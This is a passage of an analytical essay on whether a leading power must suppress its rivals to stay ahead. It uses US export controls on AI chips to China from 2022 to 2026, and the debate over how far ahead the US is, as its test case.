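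More followers make victory harder, because the leader has to defeat all of them. If it had a 90 percent chance of defeating each of five followers, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of defeating all five would be 59 percent. It would also have to divide its resources among several attacks. An AI that did not know whether it was ahead would have another reason to defend itself first, since a more advanced system might already be preparing an attack.

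Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define an attack as something that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence. This makes one victory enough by definition, but it does not deal with rivals that appear later. If anyone can build a new AI, the victor must prevent this or keep every newcomer more than 20 days behind. Instead of using a temporary lead once, the victor would then have to hold others down permanently.

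The leader could instead use its temporary advantage to make future attacks harder for everyone. Suppose it helps establish shared inspections and better defences, after which an attack takes 100 days to prepare and a defence takes five. Even an actor with a 90-day lead could then not disable the others. The arrangement would not depend on anyone's supremacy, so it would keep working after the original leader fell behind. The leader would have given up premise 5, the requirement that its lead never run out, so it could let its rivals grow.

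An institution that depends on its founder's power might not last so well. Powell cites Robert Gilpin's explanation of the great wars that decide which state dominates. The winner sets up an order that suits its interests. Power later shifts while the division of benefits stays the same, and the order becomes harder to maintain as the mismatch grows. Institutions created with a temporary lead would therefore need some way to give rising members more influence.

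### Why rich citizens do not threaten the state

Most governments do not keep their citizens poor to stay stronger than them. Their superiority in organised force can last for generations while incomes rise many times over. If the leader could have the same relationship with its rivals, premise 6 would be false.

Taxes are one reason this works. Suppose a government collects 30 percent of national output and spends a tenth of that, or 3 percent of output, on its army and police. If a citizen with half a percent of national output spent it all on a private army, the government would still outspend that citizen six to one. If the whole economy became 20 times as large, the ratio would be the same.

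Citizens also start without armies, and raising one takes long enough that the police can notice. Citizens have different interests and seldom all unite against the state, while soldiers and officials have reasons to obey it. Where courts and elections restrain the government, citizens can grow rich with less fear that it will use its strength to take everything they own.

The state can also enforce promises that its citizens could not otherwise trust. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust the other's promise unless a sheriff enforces it. Expecting to meet many times doesn't help, because the victim of a betrayal would be dead and unable to punish it later.

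Powell notes that authoritarian elites sometimes refuse to make profitable investments that would make it easier for opponents to depose them. These rulers hold down their own people for the same reason that a leader might hold down a rival, so in such cases the domestic comparison supports premise 6.

Unlike citizens, rival states already have armies, collect their own taxes and control territory that outsiders cannot easily inspect. A single rival may also produce a large share of the world's output, while even the richest citizen usually controls only a small share of their country's.

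To recreate the domestic arrangement, the leader would have to collect something like a tax. Suppose it receives 10 percent of a rival's output each year for a peacekeeping force and allows the rival to spend only 1 percent on its own military. The peacekeepers could then outspend the rival's military ten to one, even if the rival's economy became much larger than the leader's. Bostrom includes taxation among a singleton's powers, and such a tax would let the singleton grow stronger as its members grew richer.

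But rivals have good reason to refuse to enter such an arrangement, because they would have to disarm and pay for a force that might later be used against them. A leader might impose it while overwhelmingly strong, or rivals might accept it if they shared control of the force. In either case, the rivals would no longer be fully separate powers.

### Whether enforcement still requires superiority

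Someone who accepts premise 6 can reply that every rule needs an enforcer. If a rival refuses to pay its tax or admit inspectors, the leader must be able to make it comply, but a rival that has become much richer may be able to resist. The leader would then need the permanent superiority that the rules were meant to make unnecessary, and could keep it only by holding the rival down.

This reply is right that a permanent order of this kind needs lasting superiority in force, but the enforcer does not necessarily need to be richer than its rivals. A police force can arrest a billionaire because the billionaire has no comparable force ready to use. A rival's wealth threatens the order only if the rival can turn it into weapons before the enforcer intervenes.

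Suppose the peacekeeping force has received 10 percent of the rival's output for ten years and spent it all on equipment, while that output grew at 5 percent a year. If all the equipment still works, it is worth about 79 percent of the rival's current annual output. If the rival rebelled and put half its output into weapons, it would need about a year and a half to match the force's equipment. A richer rival would need just as long, because its taxes would have paid for more equipment. As long as the peacekeepers could respond within a few months, they would not have to limit the rival's wealth.

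The members could also cooperate on enforcement. If several members paid for the force and would help it against any one of them, the original leader would not need to be stronger than each rival on its own. But if most members rebelled together, or if the force split between them, the original leader might lack both the wealth and the weapons to restore order.

The calculation also assumes that the rival has to match the leader's whole force. If the rival needs only a fixed number of weapons to do unacceptable harm, growth lets it build them sooner, as in the example of the forbidden arsenal. With automated factories, a rich rival might go from peaceful production to a dangerous arsenal in days. If no defence could raise the number of weapons the rival needed, the leader would have to limit the rival's wealth or closely monitor its factories and laboratories.

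## The American lead over China in AI as a test case

Since 2022 the United States has tried to hold China down by keeping advanced AI chips out of the country, and to outpace it by spending heavily on American technology. Britain did much the same with its rivals during the Industrial Revolution.

### Britain's bans on machinery and emigration

In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to recruit British artisans for work abroad, and an artisan who ignored an official warning to come home could lose his property. In 1774 it banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen, and it later extended the ban to other machinery.

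Emigrants who knew how the machines worked took much of the technology out of Britain. Samuel Slater apprenticed in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789, and had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building textile machinery in what is now Belgium by about 1800. British machine makers complained that the export ban drove away foreign customers, who learned to build their own machines. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824, allowed some machinery exports under licence from 1825, and repealed the ban in 1843.

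Britain was still the leading industrial power in 1843, and the American economy did not become larger than Britain's until the 1870s. The bans may have prolonged Britain's lead, but Britain stayed ahead for about three decades after repealing them, so its lead must have had other causes too.

Slater could rebuild a spinning machine from memory because American carpenters and smiths could make the parts. An engineer who remembers the design of an advanced AI chip still needs ASML's machines and a factory that only a few companies know how to run. A ban on exporting chips therefore has a better chance of working than the British bans had.

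### From a sliding scale to the largest possible lead

In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a change in the purpose of American export controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) described the older policy as a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. He said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

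The two policies restrain a rival very differently. Suppose chips double in performance every two years. A leader that sells only chips two generations old keeps a 4:1 advantage, and the chips its rival can buy improve as fast as its own. If the leader instead never sells anything better than today's best chip, and the rival cannot make better ones itself, the advantage reaches 4:1 after four years and 32:1 after ten.

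Sullivan's strategy also included outpacing China. He cited $52 billion of federal money for American chip factories and research, and he wanted to attract foreign scientists and work more closely with allies. But he thought export controls could also weaken an adversary's forces over time, as well as prevent it from making gains. The restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He did not say how large a lead would be enough or when the policy would end.

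The next month, the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. The rules used fixed performance limits, so Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made slower, compliant versions for Chinese customers. The government tightened the limits a year later. Since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, exporters have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country.

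In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to much of the world through its AI Diffusion Rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused another rule that had extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates.

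The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, loosened the chip controls in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review. Exporters have to certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and a laboratory in the United States has to test the chips. Exporters can ship China at most half as much of each product as American customers have received.

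This was a partial return to the sliding scale, since the H200 was by then a generation behind Nvidia's best chips. Suppose American customers bought 2 million H200s and 3 million newer chips, each three times as powerful. China could then buy up to 1 million H200s, and even if it bought them all, the United States would add 11 times as much computing power. The rule still presumed refusal for Chinese companies' operations in other countries, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting an H200 in Shanghai than in Singapore.

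### Closing the route through other countries

Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, and smugglers brought others into China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that is about a million chips.

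Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it shipped them, so the difference suggests that most of this equipment travelled through other countries. That would be legal for ordinary servers, but the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, a typical price for AI servers.

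Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade visible in public data at $11 billion or more in 2026. At eight chips per $400,000 server, that would be about 220,000 chips, well short of a million. The rest of their estimate depends on earlier years and on private data, which their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells to subscribers. They think the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

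In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licences to supply Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. On 16 November it also restricted remote access, explaining that companies should not be able to get around existing restrictions by using computers in third countries (quoted in CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, 2026). The rule states a broader aim, to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (quoted in Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

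Under the US rule described in Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, suppliers need a licence for any data centre that serves Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of a standard measure of computing power. A chip at the January rule's limit counts for 21,000 units, so about 570 such chips reach the threshold. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, and countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

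The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. To restrain China, the United States has therefore begun to restrict sales to five other countries that it does not treat as rivals.

### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead differ widely. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that some experts put it at three years or more in late 2022. By early 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, they were counting in months. In July 2026, after new models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba, the lead seemed to have shrunk to weeks. (Alibaba owns the newspaper that published Chow's article.)

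Epoch AI has measured the lead more systematically, using an index that combines many capability tests. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that led the index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

A related measure compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through their developer. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, while the leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed. In October 2025, Epoch AI put open models three months behind closed ones. Between January and May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points on its index.

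Other estimates use percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 percent on one leaderboard. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By then, a Chinese model had taken first place in one category, coding by AI agents. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the lead at about 3 percent.

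The latest reports are less favourable to China. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on training with American models' answers.

### Why percentages and months disagree

Four models from Epoch AI's index show how a lead can look small in percent and large in months:

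| Model | Developer's country | Released | Score | Score with zero moved up 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 150.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | November 2025 | 153.5 | 53.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | April 2026 | 151.6 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | United States | April 2026 | 159.4 | 59.4 |

In April 2026 Kimi K2.6 scored 5 percent lower than GPT-5.5 Pro. The first American model to score higher than Kimi was Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. The American lead over Kimi was therefore 5 percent when measured by score and five months when measured by time.

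The percentage gap depends on where the scale starts. Epoch AI sets its scale by giving GPT-5 a score of 150 and an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a score of 130. If it had used 50 and 30 instead, as in the last column, the gap between Kimi and GPT-5.5 Pro would be 13 percent, but the lag would still be five months.

The same problem affects leaderboards that use chess-style ratings. A model rated 1,460 is 2.7 percent behind one rated 1,500, and people comparing their answers should prefer the higher-rated model about 56 percent of the time. If every rating were 1,000 points lower, the gap would be 8 percent, but people's preferences would be the same.

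Tests with a maximum score cause another problem, because the percentage gap has to shrink as both sides approach the maximum. If the American model gets 90 percent of questions right and the Chinese model scores 6 percent less, the Chinese model makes about one and a half times as many errors. If the American model later reaches 97 percent and the gap falls to 3 percent, the Chinese model makes almost twice as many. The percentage gap can therefore shrink even as the Chinese model becomes less reliable relative to the American one.

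A lead measured in months is easier to compare, but it jumps when a company releases a new model. Counting back to when an American model first passed Kimi's level gives a lead of five months, but Gemini 3 Pro passed that level in a single large jump. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 12 points between April 2025 and April 2026. At that pace, the gap of nearly 8 points between Kimi and GPT-5.5 Pro amounts to almost eight months of progress. The scores are also uncertain by several points, and all these comparisons leave out unreleased models.

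How much the American lead over China matters depends on the pace of AI progress as well as the time lag, because the same lag means a larger ratio between the two countries' capabilities when progress is faster.

### How Chinese developers copy American ones

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. Some are homegrown and come from China's own chips, researchers and data. Others derive from the United States, through smuggled chips, training on American models' answers, spying, returning employees, or the help that American models give to Chinese researchers.

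Published research is the easiest thing to copy. Even a result without a method can be useful to rivals, as OpenAI's graph of o1's performance was. Open weights help them more, because a company that downloads a finished model can improve it without paying for the original training. Open weights also help Chinese companies learn from each other and let American companies learn from them.

A company can also learn from a closed model through distillation. It sends the model many questions, collects the answers, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) would cost $20,000 at $10 per million tokens. The American developer may have spent far more finding out how to make a model that produces such answers.

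American companies can make distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning and closing suspicious accounts, but a customer who is distilling a model can look much like a heavy user. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Analysts thought this explained only part of the narrowing gap, because the Chinese companies had also become more efficient.

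Former employees know things that neither papers nor a model's answers contain, such as which experiments failed. A company that hires them can avoid repeating those experiments, as Slater could in Rhode Island.

The steady lag in Epoch AI's data fits the earlier diffusion model, in which a follower that relies heavily on copying can stay close behind the leader but can't pass it. The lag could also arise if Chinese companies made nearly all their own discoveries but had fewer chips. The two explanations differ in how quickly Chinese companies would catch up if American companies slowed down, which is the case that interests tilmanr and Schaeffer. If Chinese companies could match the American pace without copying, they would close a seven-month lag in seven months, but at half that pace they would need 14. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may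 contribute a lot to Chinese progress and American companies could do something about it.

### What limits on computing power can slow

AI developers need chips to train models, run the experiments that improve the next model, and serve customers. Export controls can slow all of this work in China, but they cannot remove chips already there or stop Chinese researchers from finding ways to do more with fewer chips.

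Chip shortages seem to limit training less than one might expect from the export controls. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. GPT-5, released three months earlier, took about 7 × 10²⁵, or 16 times as many, and scored only 5 points higher, a gap of about five months at the pace of progress since then.

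This comparison probably exaggerates Chinese efficiency. Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. The figures also leave out failed experiments, and if a Chinese model was trained on the outputs of American models, it benefited from American computing power too. But the figures suggest that a country with far less computing power can be only a few months behind.

A chip shortage may hurt a country more in running AI models than in developing them. If two countries have equally good and equally efficient models, the one with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies. As AI systems take over research, the country with more chips will also have more researchers. A lag that stayed roughly constant while people did most of the research could then widen, even if export controls never became stricter.

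The new limits on remote access may push Chinese companies to train their models at home and run them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

### Did the controls preserve the lead?

Supporters of the controls can point out that Chinese companies have had to work around a chip shortage for years. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts say American developers use plentiful Nvidia chips to get the best possible performance, while Chinese developers look for cheaper methods. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. The scale of smuggling also suggests that Chinese-made chips were not a good enough substitute, since buyers would otherwise have had little reason to risk it.

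When factories cannot make enough chips for everyone, restricting exports gives the leader more chips and its rival fewer. Suppose American companies buy 80 of every 100 chips and Chinese companies buy 20, a ratio of 4:1. If a new rule redirects ten of the chips bound for China to American buyers, the ratio rises to 9:1, and the chip maker loses no sales.

When there is no shortage, the chip maker does lose sales. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 after the US government began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November 2026 rule. Some of that business may return once the companies have licences. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four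 Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for data centres there on hold.

Opponents also argue that the controls sped up Chinese self-reliance. Chinese chip makers that could not compete with Nvidia gained customers who had no other supplier, and the money from those customers pays for better chips. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) gives the example of Meituan, a food-delivery company that trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. The model reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by the end of June 2026.

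But China wanted its own chip industry before Sullivan's speech. Its government set up a large chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority in its 2015 industrial plan. In 2025, it discouraged companies from buying the H20 after the United States allowed sales to resume. This could mean that China would have pursued self-reliance anyway, or that the earlier controls convinced its leaders not to depend on American suppliers.

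Both sides of this argument could be right, for different periods. Suppose that without controls China would obtain 100,000 advanced chips this year, growing by 30 percent a year. With controls it obtains only 40,000, but the number grows by 50 percent a year because its own industry develops faster. The controls reduce its annual supply for a little over six years. After ten, China obtains about 2.3 million chips a year instead of 1.4 million. A leader that needs to get through a dangerous five-year period might accept this trade, but if it wants to stay ahead forever, China's faster growth would eventually outweigh any head start.

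### Why nobody can observe the alternative

To measure what the controls achieved, a researcher would need to know how far behind China would be without them. If the observed lag is seven months, the controls may have lengthened a lag that would have been two months, or they may have provoked a faster Chinese effort and shortened a lag that would have been a year.

Comparing the periods before and after October 2022 does not help much in judging the effect of the controls. Estimates of the lead fell from years to months while they were in force, but OpenAI released ChatGPT only a few weeks after the controls began, and investment and public interest in AI rose rapidly in both countries. Chinese companies had bought chips beforehand and could buy Nvidia's slower versions afterwards. The full effect of a chip shortage might also take several years to appear, as old chips wear out and new models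 need more chips.

The French company Mistral offers a rough comparison. It could buy American chips throughout this period, yet its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 4 points below a model Alibaba had released in April. Access to chips was not enough to keep up. But China has more AI researchers and a much larger domestic market than France, so the comparison cannot show how China would have done with unlimited chips.

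Epoch AI's range of four to 14 months is so wide that if the controls had changed the average lag by two months in either direction, the effect would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary timing of new releases.

### What four years can show about a permanent lead

The American lead over China in AI is evidence that a leader can stay ahead for several years while a follower copies a great deal. It cannot show whether the lead depended on holding the follower down, because the United States was investing and restricting exports at the same time.

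Four years of observations are also too few to show which side will grow faster in the long run. In the earlier random walk, with a volatility of 10 percent a year, they would leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points in either direction on the average difference in growth rates. Detecting a one-point advantage would take about 400 years, or longer if AI has been more volatile than the random walk, as it probably has.

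Gul contrasts the three American companies at the frontier with dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models, so China would stay in the race even if one or two of them failed. If each of 30 companies had a 5 percent chance of a major advance in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 79 percent, about the same as for three companies with a 40 percent chance each. But dozens of companies have to share a limited supply of chips, which lowers each one's chance.

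The American goal is also narrower than a singleton's. The controls restrict particular chips and leave most of China's economy alone, and a lead in AI has not enabled the United States to stop China from threatening it with nuclear weapons. But if AI comes to drive most economic growth, restricting AI chips would mean restricting growth in general.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle than technology to a permanent lead that depends on export controls, because every future government would have to keep enforcing them. In about four years, the United States has tightened the controls, abandoned one extension, loosened them and tightened them again. If each new presidential term brought a 10 percent chance that the government would drop them for good, they would more likely than not be gone within seven terms, or 28 years.
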